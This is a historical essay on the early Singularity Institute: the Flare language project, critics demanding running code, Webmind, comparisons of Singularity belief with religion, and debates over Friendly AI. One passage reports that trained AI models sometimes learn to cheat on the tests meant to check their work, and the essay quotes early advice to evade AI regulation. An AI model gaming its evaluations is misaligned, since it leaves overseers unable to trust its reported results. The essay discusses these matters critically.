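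Yudkowsky replied that he could burn himself out trying to give everything to everyone. The institute's one full-time worker was busy with Friendly AI, and it could not start on Flare until it had somebody to run the project full-time. Tymes pointed out that he had been volunteering for that job. His situation had since changed and he might no longer be able to do it, but there were others, so he advised Yudkowsky to post whatever he had and let someone else take over. Tymes wanted running code, or at least an outline without any "undefined magic happens here" bits.

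Tymes was not hostile. He thought there was at best a few percent chance that the publicity from *Wired* would attract people who could make the project real, and he was afraid Yudkowsky would keep them waiting too.

Brian Atkins, the institute's director, answered for Yudkowsky, who was about to leave for a conference. Atkins said Flare would be useful but not essential. The institute hoped to write a specification that summer and planned to start coding the AI itself late in the year, using the existing language Python.

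Yudkowsky made his own defence in an email to McCullagh, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He said the institute had never pretended to have code, was begging for the money to write some, and would do what it could to make the Singularity safer until the money came. He was baffled that people got angry about this, and asked if they thought code came from "hiding out in the basement until you've written a complete working AI". He also asked how anyone would know the institute was worth funding if it did nothing in the meantime.

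This is a reasonable answer to the anonymous researcher. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute had begun accepting donations on 8 April, only eleven days before the article. But the answer doesn't address Tymes, who had volunteered and asked only for the specifications.

### What was Flare for?

Matthew Gingell asked what the Flare programming language could do that justified inventing "a completely new wheel". It was a natural question, because many programming languages already existed.

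Yudkowsky proposed to base Flare on XML, a format for storing data with labels attached. Anyone can add a label to a piece of XML without damaging what is already there. Flare would use this format for the program, its data and, ideally, a record of what the program was doing at each moment. Yudkowsky called the idea "annotative" programming. He believed that people think by noting arbitrary facts about things, and that programs should be able to do the same.

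His clearest example came two months later on SL4, in *Flare vs LISP* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Suppose one programmer's code attaches information to an object belonging to another programmer's code. In Python or Perl, the second programmer's code might overwrite the addition, and a third programmer's code would have no standard way to find out what it meant. Flare would have built-in rules to prevent the overwriting and provide a standard way to find the meaning. The institute also hoped such a language would let an AI examine and alter its own source code. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky making that case.

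Gingell wasn't impressed, since programmers could already attach information to code. Yudkowsky replied that he had searched more than a dozen languages, including Lisp and Haskell, and that none handled annotations well. He said that just having Flare in mind had improved his Python. For example, the program that maintained his web pages read pieces of code from an XML file and used their labels to organise them. Gingell replied that this was generally called a macro preprocessor, a standard tool for assembling program text from smaller pieces. He suggested that Yudkowsky leave the list and "accomplish something that can speak for itself", or get used to answering questions.

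By this time Yudkowsky had asked Gingell to stop bugging him. Yudkowsky protested that he had come to announce Friendly AI, which he had written up, but people kept asking about Flare, which he had not yet documented. He said that if he dropped everything to document Flare, they would complain about some other part of the plan. Gingell replied that Friendly AI did not interest him, because it meant discussing what kind of airbag to put on "an imaginary hydrogen bomb". He thought anyone with a great idea for a language could explain it in a hundred words.

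Samantha Atkins raised the most serious technical problem, which was close to Finney's complaint about the codic cortex. She told Yudkowsky that nobody knew how to write labels that describe a program's purpose precisely enough for a machine to reason about it. Flare would give programmers a convenient place to store such labels but wouldn't help them write any.

That August, Conley (2001), in *Representing code as XML*, asked Lisp programmers whether Flare might make AI programming much easier than Lisp did. Most replies were scornful. One complained that the project's copyright belonged to a site "weird beyond what's normally tolerated outside of the asylum".

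But Kaz Kylheku, another Lisp programmer, gave a technical reason to doubt Flare. Because XML is tedious to type, people would write Flare programs in a more readable notation called FlareSpeak, which the system would translate into XML. As far as Kylheku could tell, the system could not always translate the XML back. If one program altered another, the people who wrote the altered program might then be unable to read it in FlareSpeak. Lisp avoids this problem because what the programmer types corresponds almost exactly to the structure the machine works on, and Lisp programmers had been writing programs that write programs for decades. If Kylheku was right, Flare was worse than Lisp, a much older language, for writing programs that change other programs, which was one of the main things the institute wanted Flare for.

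### Why prose hides the gaps

Internet engineers had a motto, "rough consensus and running code", coined in 1992 by David Clark, one of the internet's designers. They had seen plenty of elegant specifications that nobody could implement. Their distrust of untested designs applies strongly to AI, because everyday words for thinking hide how much work is involved.

Yudkowsky wanted his first AI to notice "obvious similarities" between things. Most readers would accept that phrase because people notice such similarities all the time, but a programmer has to decide which things the AI should compare. A thousand stored objects make 499,500 pairs, and any two objects are alike in some way, as a shoe and a sandwich both weigh less than a car. The program therefore needs a rule for which similarities count as obvious. A programmer who runs a bad rule will probably discover the problem the same afternoon,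 while someone who only writes about the rule may never discover it.

Running code was a fair test of both the institute's promise to build a mind and Yudkowsky's claim to have something close to code. He had very nearly arranged such a test.

### Webmind

The test would have taken place at Webmind, a New York company trying to build a thinking machine. Yudkowsky told Tymes that he had visited the company and that its founder, Ben Goertzel, had asked him how to make Webmind's existing design friendly. Yudkowsky put his other work aside and wrote Goertzel a paper, with diagrams, in about a week. Webmind then closed at the beginning of April.

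The episode counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because he could evidently produce a document quickly when somebody had a program to use it in. It doesn't show whether the design would have worked, and nobody could any longer try it on the system he wrote it for.

Webmind had a great deal of code. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel 2001), its founder recalls that he started with a theory of mind from his academic work and no experience of large-scale software engineering. To pay for the thinking machine, the company sold a program that predicted financial markets partly by reading the news. One of its backers used to tell other investors that if the venture failed, they could at least say at parties they had been in on "a really interesting swindle".

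Webmind said in its bankruptcy notice that it had scheduled its AI Engine, which was supposed to reach human-level intelligence, for completion in mid-2002. Staff who wanted to continue the work founded the Real AI Institute, which reported that the company had written 750,000 lines of Java. They thought they had got perhaps three-quarters of the way to real AI before they became bogged down in the technical problems of a large software project.

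Nobody outside the company could check an estimate like "three-quarters", and the insiders probably couldn't either, since nobody had ever finished such a machine. Goertzel remembers an investor who was asked if the software would work and replied, "What does 'work' mean?" Leitl's demand for a killer demo was better than the anonymous researcher's demand for running code, because a demo has to do something that earlier programs could not, while a team can write three-quarters of a million lines without learning whether its theory of mind is right.

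### Safety before there was anything to make safe

The demand for code is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky's warning. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to tell them to build a working bomb before raising the question. But they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of minds, so he could give reasons to worry but couldn't work out how likely a disaster was.

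His case for starting early was fairly modest. He told *Wired* that any fool could design an AI that was friendly if nothing went wrong, and that he wanted one that would be friendly even if everything went wrong. If AI was fifty years away, people would have that long to plan. Someone could accept this and still believe that the institute would never write useful code.

In June 2002 Leitl told a list member who was defending Yudkowsky, "If I thought such efforts had a chance I'd use plastique, not words." He still considered the ideas dangerous, because they might inspire people more likely to succeed. He had reason to worry. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, which later built AlphaGo, used the institute's annual Singularity Summit to reach Peter Thiel, who became one of their first major investors.

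Halevy was right that making a machine reasonably intelligent would take an enormous effort. But companies now have systems that he would surely have called reasonably intelligent in 2001, and making them reliably behave as intended has been harder than he predicted.

Gingell's joke about the airbag was unfair as a response to the worry, but it was a good criticism of the design. Yudkowsky was designing safety features for a mind with an explicit system of goals, which programmers would lay out and the AI could inspect. Today's trained systems have no such list of goals in their code. You can see that a machine will need safety features before you know what kind of machine it will be, but it is very hard to design them in detail.

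### The plan and its missing first steps

Engineers who wanted code early would have liked much of "The Plan to Singularity", the programme Yudkowsky published at the start of 2000. He worked backwards from the seed AI to the tools its builders would need. The first was a cut-down version of Flare. Alongside it, programmers would write "Chrystalyn", a simple AI with hand-designed parts. He did not expect Chrystalyn to be truly intelligent, but it would find bugs, convert data between formats and help move programs between operating systems.

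Chrystalyn was supposed to fund later development. Businesses spent vast sums on software, so they would adopt an AI that made software cheaper and then have a reason to improve it. Later versions would lead to a compiler that could optimise itself, and eventually to the seed AI. Yudkowsky called this "mundane AI" and wanted to avoid the usual promise to replace human experts.

The shrewdest part of the plan was its proposal for AI that writes and debugs software, which has since become a large business. Yudkowsky was wrong about how people would make such a tool, but he correctly predicted why they would want one and that it would feed back into AI research.

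He had also anticipated the engineers' complaint. In the plan, he confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software that people announce but never release). He had half a megabyte of private notes on Flare but no finished design, and he thought he could write a proper description in about a month. Programmers did not get even a rough description until July 2001, a year and a half later.

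By then the institute had replaced the open project with a small private team and had dropped the useful early products. When a list member asked why it did not recruit volunteers on SourceForge, a site for shared programming projects, Yudkowsky replied that open-source projects rarely get started without "running code that does something cool". A general intelligence might need a huge amount of programming before it could even say "Hello world". Yudkowsky added that the team could not just write a specification and divide up the work, because everyone would need a deep understanding of the whole.

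He may have been right about this, but it made the new plan much riskier than the old one. Chrystalyn would have shown fairly soon whether his ideas about AI were any good. Under the new plan, the institute could spend years on a mistaken theory without finding out.

Flare went ahead as an open-source project, at first without funding. In *PROJ* (2001), an email to the list that July, Yudkowsky said he would prefer a leader who lived near him in Atlanta, partly because meeting in person would reduce how much he had to write. He seems not to have accepted Tymes's point that he would find the gaps by writing. Eight days after the email, the institute announced that a programmer, Dmitriy Myshkin, would lead the project.

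The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) opens with the heading "Earth needs Flare" and promises concepts never seen before in a programming language. The Singularity Institute (2001) said on the project's website that it hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It seemed unclear how much the AI depended on Flare. Brian Atkins said in April that the AI could do without it, while Yudkowsky said in August that it was necessary, although the AI's first milestones did not involve it.

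The institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003. It had decided that trying to solve AI with a new programming language only showed that it did not yet understand the problem. Samantha Atkins had told Yudkowsky something close to this at the start. Full-scale work on the AI itself had still not begun in late 2005, four years after the date Brian Atkins had given for the first code, and the institute had only tentative plans to write it in C++ or Java.

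### From building AI to opposing it

From 2000 to 2006, the institute told the US tax authorities that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that this stated purpose changed in 2007. While the institute still planned to build such an AI, it wrote a guide for would-be seed AI programmers. The blogger who later wrote *Yudkowsky and MIRI* at first took the guide for a parody, and quotes its warning that there might be only a few places for "nongeniuses" and very tight competition for them.

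By 2011 the institute was working on very different things. Karnofsky (2011), whose organisation GiveWell evaluates charities, asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing. The first item they listed was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as diet and nutrition. In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, shifted to mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2018 it decided to keep much of its research private by default, in case publication helped somebody build something dangerous. Tymes had advised Yudkowsky to do the opposite and publish even his unfinished notes, so that others could build on them.

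Yudkowsky's reasons for building AI had begun to change long before this. McCullagh quoted an early essay in which he wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," and said he would side with the machines if it came down to them or us. The *Timeline* dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He still thought for some years afterwards that the answer was to build a friendly one first.

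He changed his mind even more completely about whether governments should intervene. In "The Plan to Singularity", he had told supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and evade it if it passed. He advised them to keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move the project to Australia or China, or to go underground. The 2001 document on Friendly AI was calmer but still dismissive. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a critic of the institute, quotes the document's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

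In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in *Time*, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". MIRI set up an AI governance team the following year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. On that view, the engineers who told him in 2001 to stop writing and start coding gave him dangerous advice.

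## Was belief in the Singularity a kind of religion?

Critics of the Singularity wondered why so many clever people believed in it when there was no program to look at. One popular explanation was that the belief met the same needs as a religion. Some of the people who made this comparison most carefully still thought the Singularity was likely.

David Brin, a science-fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics, placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes that people could rise to a higher state of being, in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion. For most of history, people had hoped to get there through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the twentieth century, some put their faith in knowledge and technique, which Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, space colonies and nuclear power too cheap to meter. Another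 was the recent belief, held by many Extropians, that encrypting every message would set everyone free.

Brin noticed that people with such dreams often felt contempt for the society around them. They expected to find salvation outside a culture "that is often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

His examples do not all fail in the same way. Space colonies were never built, but nuclear power stations work, and only their promised price was unrealistic. People who wrongly expect a machine to bring salvation can still be right that it will work.

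Brin then said he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity" because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept." He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save humanity. This was an example of the wishful thinking he was warning about, since needing something to happen does not make it likely.

Max More wrote that the Singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He drew the most sensible conclusion from this, that an idea with so much appeal needed critical examination. Unlike many people who made the comparison with religion, he then examined the idea.

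### Where the questions stopped

In a passage that Damien Broderick quoted in a comment, Anders Sandberg warned against treating the Singularity as a "Transcension", in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. He wrote that discussions of it tended to end with somebody declaring that "we cannot predict anything" about the world afterwards, much as religious believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He thought it also made people feel helpless, because they saw the change as all-powerful and inevitable.

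Hanson had the same complaint. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Another commenter thought the mathematical sound of the word "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect an instantaneous jump, and suggested calling it "the transcendence" instead, but that word has religious connotations.

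Damien Sullivan objected more narrowly to Yudkowsky's belief in "Powers", beings whose thoughts humans are intrinsically unable to understand. He saw no sign that this belief was more than religious faith, though he admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

Yudkowsky's own comment contains the clearest case of an argument closed to objections. He held that the Singularity was good because superintelligent beings would be better than us at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. He added that they would think of any rational objection we could, and that if they exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that a suitably upgraded version of you "would helpfully commit suicide".

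On this reasoning, even the death of everyone on Earth would not count against the claim that the Singularity was good. Theologians have defended God's goodness in a similar way after earthquakes. Yudkowsky did allow one exception, that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was not a matter of truth. He gave up this optimism within a few years, so he was evidently open to persuasion.

### Lanier's word for it

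Jaron Lanier called the outlook an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world and humanity's final fate. In his manifesto, he described an "astonishing belief in an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes" and accused its adherents of believing, as Marxists had, that history was predestined. He thought people should see AI as "a belief system instead of a technology". Attempts to prove that a computer could be conscious reminded him of the old proofs of God's existence.

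Harvey Blume, who discussed the manifesto in The American Prospect, wrote that an eschatology gives a theory's followers a "sense of mounting historical tension" and a great event to wait for. He thought the movement might have its Marx in the philosopher Daniel Dennett but did not yet have a Lenin.

Lanier also thought the belief was already doing harm, because programmers who expected computers to write their own software soon were too willing to accept bad software now. He blamed this attitude for the features in Microsoft Word that guess what the user is trying to type. But he gave no evidence that Word's designers expected the Singularity, and they may simply have thought that people would like the features.

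He acknowledged that whether computers deserve the empathy we give to people was ultimately a matter of faith, and that he excluded them because of his own faith.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

In popular American Christianity, the rapture is the moment when Christ takes all true believers up into the air. Singularity enthusiasts used the word for the event they expected. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky gave "Techno-Rapture" as another name for the final runaway stage. Williams (1999) reported that Extropians used a similar term as a joke, in *On our way to the technorapture*, a book review for the technology magazine *Red Herring*.

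The best-known comparison of the Singularity to religion comes from *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. According to the SF Encyclopedia, one of its characters calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The statistician Cosma Shalizi used the phrase in the title of an admiring review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. A later article in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, credits MacLeod with the first use.

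This seems to be the earliest printed use anyone has found, but MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012) records an online discussion in which the novelist Charles Stross says that MacLeod got it from elsewhere. Stross promised to ask him again, but warned that he might not remember the answer.

Stross did much to spread the joke, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". In *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future, he begins his answer on the Singularity with "Forget it." Canavan (2008) reproduces an article in which Stross complains that science-fiction writers had made the Singularity a substitute for "magic pixie dust that could do anything". That is a good criticism of the novels, but it leaves open whether Vinge was right.

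In 2012 Stross and Cory Doctorow published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Neither was as hostile to the Singularity as the title suggests. Doctorow said the book showed "measured ambivalence", and Stross, who called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" the next day. In his 2018 talk *dude you broke the future*, however, Stross rejected the Singularity as a way to explain the future, remarking that he was a vehement atheist. But atheism doesn't settle whether a machine can design a better machine.

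Engineers picked up the joke too. *Singularity Watch*, on the website of the religious magazine First Things, reports with some pleasure that IEEE Spectrum called the Singularity "the Rapture for geeks". It also quotes IEEE Spectrum's explanation of why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people now alive will live indefinitely: "Because we all know it's wrong." Readers have to take that first sentence largely on faith, though the journalist went on to criticise Kurzweil's reasoning.

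### Kurzweil and the end times

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner took the comparison more seriously. In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), he compared Kurzweil's forecasts with those of popular Christian writers. The closest match was Hal Lindsey, who wrote a very popular guide to the end of the world with Carole Carlson in 1970. Lindsey expected the rapture first, then seven years of tribulation, then a thousand years of paradise and finally a new heaven and earth.

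| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| When | Within about 40 years of the founding of Israel in 1948 | Human-level AI in 2029, the Singularity in 2045 |
| Evidence | Biblical prophecies and current events | Growth curves and brain research |
| Cause | God | People and their machines |
| Bodies | New ones that do not age, hurt or decay | Some people now alive live indefinitely |
| Who benefits | Believers in Christ | Nearly everyone, as prices fall almost to nothing |
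| Last stage | Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them | Intelligence transforms the cosmos |

Kurzweil and Lindsey promise very similar things, but for quite different reasons. An engineer who wants to dispute Kurzweil's forecast can measure the price of computing or ask how well anyone understands the brain, but nobody can test Lindsey's in a comparable way.

Cole-Turner also quotes the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who defines "Apocalyptic AI" by four features: a world divided in two, a sense of alienation from it, a transcendent new world that ends the division, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. Hans Moravec's book *Robot* fits much of this definition. As Williams summarises it, vast "Minds" will eventually absorb the universe and replay all of human history in living detail, which is close to a resurrection of the dead.

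I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not fit Geraci's definition, because it does not depend on alienation or purified bodies. The definition therefore describes hopes that some people attached to the intelligence explosion, and is no reason to think the explosion impossible.

### What a motive can prove

Critics who called the Singularity a religion often meant both that believers wanted it to be true and that nobody could test it.

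There was plenty of evidence that belief in the Singularity offered the comfort of a religion. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, had discussed the Singularity at length with Kurzweil without becoming a believer. In *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), a newspaper story, he says it offers rational, unreligious people "the same comforting idea that heaven offers". The belief also affected how some people lived. Williams describes a couple who told the journalist Alex Heard that they didn't exercise and would eat all the red meat they wanted. They said they would be surprised if science had not made ageing irrelevant within 25 years, but that period has passed and people still age.

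Having a motive to believe something makes a person's belief weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Suppose you give the Singularity a 20% chance and then learn that an enthusiast believes in it. If the enthusiast had a 90% chance of believing if it was true and a 30% chance if it was false, you should raise your estimate to about 43%. If you then discover that the enthusiast had a 90% chance of believing either way, you should return to 20%, and you would need an argument about machines, rather than about the enthusiast's motives, to go lower.

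In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan objected to the suggestion that people should take the Singularity seriously because smart, accomplished people believed in it. He knew smart Catholics and Buddhists too, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He was right, but by the same reasoning, believers' longing for heaven does not make the Singularity false.

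In a well-known example from physics, Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers settled the question through observation.

Proponents' motives are most useful for suggesting where their predictions might be wrong, most obviously in the dates. Doctorow and colleagues report Kelly's remark that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity, so he will see it only if he lives unusually long or medicine improves as he expects.

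If fear of death determined the predicted dates, younger people should have predicted later ones. Vinge was about 35 years older than Yudkowsky, yet Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's range of dates was "exactly my own guess". This is weak evidence against Kelly's rule, because Yudkowsky admired Vinge and may have borrowed the range without realising it.

### Could the Singularity fail a test?

The historian Michael Bess made the second accusation in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, arguing that Kurzweil's vision of a universe with a purpose was "neither verifiable nor falsifiable". To check it, someone would have to stand outside history and see all of it at once.

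Bess was right about that part of Kurzweil's thinking. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil called evolution "a spiritual direction". He wrote that it produces ever more intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, and that people have described God as having these qualities without limit. No experiment could disprove his claim that evolution moves towards this ideal without ever reaching it.

But the same reply contains his forecasts, with dates, for hardware and software. He could be wrong about both and still not have to change what he said about God.

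But a date alone does not make a belief scientific. Lindsey also gave one, and the forty years ended in 1988 without a rapture. A better test is whether anyone can check the steps along the way. Long before a Singularity was due, engineers could check whether chips were getting cheaper, whether programs were getting better at speech or chess, and whether an AI could help design its successor. Vinge had also said in advance which signs would change his mind.

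The least testable claim was that a Singularity would come at some unspecified time, and that nobody could know anything about the world after it.

### What the believers answered

In an email to the reporter for the 2011 newspaper story, Kurzweil called any comparison with religion "incorrect", because religions arose in pre-scientific times and are "based on faith and not science". This explains how he saw his method, but it doesn't refute the comparison. People can hold a scientific-sounding belief for religious reasons, and Kurzweil had brought God into the subject himself.

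His reply to Lanier ten years earlier was better. In it, he denied that the future he expected was utopian or dystopian, since technology amplifies both our creative and our destructive natures. He also denied that any particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable. But he made an exception for the exponential pace of evolution, which he was sure would continue, and that was what Lanier meant by predestination.

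Yudkowsky gave a more practical answer in a 1998 comment. "Coding an AI isn't an ideological argument," he wrote, and if a method worked, people would use it. This was the right standard, although he had no working method.

Other defenders reinforced the comparison with religion. After the novelist William Gibson spoke of a "Geek Rapture", Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* objected that the Singularity was atheist if it was anything, but also promised that humans would create real powers to replace God's hypothetical ones. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers by 20:45 on the first day of every month. The group believed that greater awareness would make the Singularity come sooner.

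Many proponents could also point out that they were afraid. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge asked whether people could avoid progress toward superhuman intelligence and, if not, whether they could guide events "so that we may survive".

This is a good answer to the charge of wishful thinking but a poor one to the charge of apocalyptic thinking, because religions frighten people too. Lindsey, for example, told his readers that the Antichrist and a nuclear war would come before paradise.

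### The charge today

Critics still make the comparison, but the industry they apply it to is now much richer. Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology business. Epstein trained as humanist clergy under Sherwin Wine, a rabbi who did not believe in God but liked to say he had never claimed there wouldn't be one in the future.

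An opinion column in The Irish Times (December 2025) called superintelligence "hardly more plausible than the second coming itself". The columnist thought the idea was useful mainly to people who needed enormous amounts of capital to stay in the AI race. This was a financial motive, whereas critics in 2000 had suspected a longing for heaven. Investors have good reason to ask about the financial motive, but neither motive shows what the machines can do. AI's progress in mathematics over the following year did not prove that superintelligence is coming, but it was a kind of evidence that the second coming lacks.

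In the author's note at the end of his 1999 review, Williams joked that he was an experimental neural network that used "language-modeling algorithms to generate completely original text". Somebody later built such a network, but readers could not have learned that this would happen by comparing the technorapture with the Book of Revelation.

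## How did proponents deal with their critics?

By 2001 Yudkowsky had spent years answering questions about AI on mailing lists, many of them repeatedly, such as whether a machine would turn out selfish or whether morality was only a matter of opinion. This took time that he wanted to spend on designing an AI, so he tried writing every answer down in one place and also set up mailing lists where people would not keep asking the same questions.

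### "The answer to your question IS here"

Yudkowsky meant the document on Friendly AI that he released in April 2001 to settle many questions at once. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) promised readers that "The answer to your question IS here" and politely asked them to check an indexed list of frequently asked questions before sending comments. The text was 740 kilobytes long, about twice the length of the rest of the design document it belonged to. One section was titled "Anthropomorphic political rebellion is just plain silly".

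Yudkowsky answered some objections well in the FAQ. A common one was that nobody can define friendliness because all morality is relative. He replied that a clever talker might prove that a description of a computer mouse also fits a keyboard, but hardly anyone has trouble telling the two apart. He argued that if 95% of people don't want an AI to wipe out humanity, programmers have at least one definite target, though he admitted that hitting it was a separate problem.

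Other entries were worse because he treated the questions as confused. People often asked if a subgoal such as curiosity might replace the AI's main goal. He gave nine replies, and said that the question made sense for humans but was "total gibberish" when applied to AIs. In his design, the AI would value curiosity only as far as it expected curiosity to serve the main goal, and would recognise any departure from this as a bug.

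But he was describing how he wanted the AI to work, and people were asking whether it would. Their question now looks like a good one. In training, companies reward AI models for passing tests that are meant to show the model did the task, and models sometimes learn to cheat on the tests instead.

Eight hours after the announcement, Yudkowsky used the document to answer Fehlinger, who had objected to the dream of a mind without human emotions. Six of the ten links he sent led to passages on the same web page, which was about how AIs would differ from people. The passages explain why humans evolved to be selfish and to believe flattering things about themselves, and why a machine need not be like that. They show how an AI might avoid some human failings, but not how a mind could think well without emotions, which was the harder part of Fehlinger's objection. Fehlinger would have had to read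 a good deal of the document to find out whether it answered that elsewhere.

Yudkowsky also used the document to explain his opponents' motives. He called Bill Joy's proposal to halt dangerous research "implausible to the point of impossibility", because computers would keep improving and some country or small group would go ahead anyway. Besides this argument, he said that people kept making the proposal because a threat produces an emotional need to "do something, anything". In 2023 he called for a halt to advanced AI himself.

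### A list for people who agreed

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1999) set out the rules in *LIST*. He would approve each member personally. Members could propose businesses, offer each other web space and report how the public reacted to the Singularity. They could not discuss whether a future was desirable in principle, and with small exceptions they could not discuss philosophy, ethics or morality. He sent those subjects back to the Extropians list.

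He even limited the length of arguments. One member could post an article, another could respond, and the author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Anyone with more to say could continue on the Extropians list, or wait a week and publish a separate article that was just as good and original.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, wrote that the Singularitarians list should be good enough for "even people whose time is valuable". He was responding to complaints that the Extropians list had too little practical discussion, too many bad posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He also feared a "nightmare scenario" in which "enthusiastic idiots" argued with every post until the serious people left. He would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because the movement had plenty of brains but not much money.

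These rules are sensible for a group with a project, whose members do not want to keep debating whether to pursue it. But the rules also meant that the people most likely to work on the project would have to hear the basic objections somewhere else.

SL4 was less strict, and its members argued a great deal. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Its organisers also ran a chat room, which they described as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list. They warned newcomers that the helpful person answering their questions might be a visitor from another chat room who thought the Singularity "is a kind of fish".

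An exchange on SL4 in December 2001 shows how this changed the argument. Jeff Bone, a list member, was disputing the Sysop with Brian Atkins. He doubted that any mind could protect people from every earthquake and supernova, and did not think anyone could define the "most perfect universe" that Atkins wanted it to create. Bone also thought the case for Friendliness was circular. Atkins had written that the AI, if it stayed Friendly, would not choose to become anything "not worth the risks". This is true more or less by definition, so it does not show how likely the AI is to stay Friendly.

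Bone's criticism was sharp, and he went on to describe "the fundamental failure of Friendliness". Yet he also told Atkins that he was "rooting for you guys" and that superintelligent AI "can't happen fast enough". When Atkins dismissed never building such a mind as a fantasy, Bone replied that he would never suggest it. They discussed whether a superintelligence could predict earthquakes, but neither asked whether the institute could build one, which somebody like Gingell would have asked almost at once on the Extropians list.

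### Bill Hibbard reads the document

SL4 also carried the most thorough debate about Friendly AI in these years. In May 2003 Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted his critique there and on another AI list. Nobody could tell him to go and read the document, because he had read it and cited it by section number. He also accepted that advanced AI was coming and that it might be very dangerous. Hibbard had four objections:

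1. Yudkowsky had neglected politics. Rich companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and would give them values such as profit and military power, unless a strong public movement forced governments to regulate them.
2. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously.
3. The AI could work out what "friendliness" meant only once it was superintelligent, because it would first have to know most humans well enough to separate what they share from what is personal. Until then, its programmers could teach it whatever they liked.
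4. Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence was based on Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind adjusts probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought this was not enough without sensory experience and learning from rewards.

Yudkowsky answered point by point the next day. He replied "Yes, I know" to the complaint about undefined words and called his document "confessedly incomplete". He did not have a finished theory, which would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations the AI knew how to perform. He also agreed that the theory needed to specify how to teach the AI. Two years earlier he had told readers that the answer to their question was in the text, but the two answers Hibbard looked for were missing.

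On the fourth point, Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard replied that he had never proposed non-Bayesian reasoning. He said he had meant that Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence was incomplete, so some of the safety guidelines covered things any sufficiently intelligent mind would do anyway. For example, one guideline required the AI to model the process that had created it.

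Yudkowsky conceded almost nothing about politics. He thought that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it chosen values could also give it fair ones, and that anyone who did not would lose control of it. He therefore said that people who fought over its values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". This argument is strong if the first advanced AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, but much weaker if companies spend years selling systems that mostly do what their owners want, as has happened so far. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such systems might be a matter of "ordinary politics", but said they were not the kind of AI he worried about. He referred Hibbard to the third part of his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* for an explanation of the kind he did worry about.

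Yudkowsky also listed six beliefs that he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposals, and disagreed with all of them. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was putting words into his mouth.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard believed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term" |
| Power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones |
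| There will be no seed AI and no hard takeoff | "Where did this come from?" |
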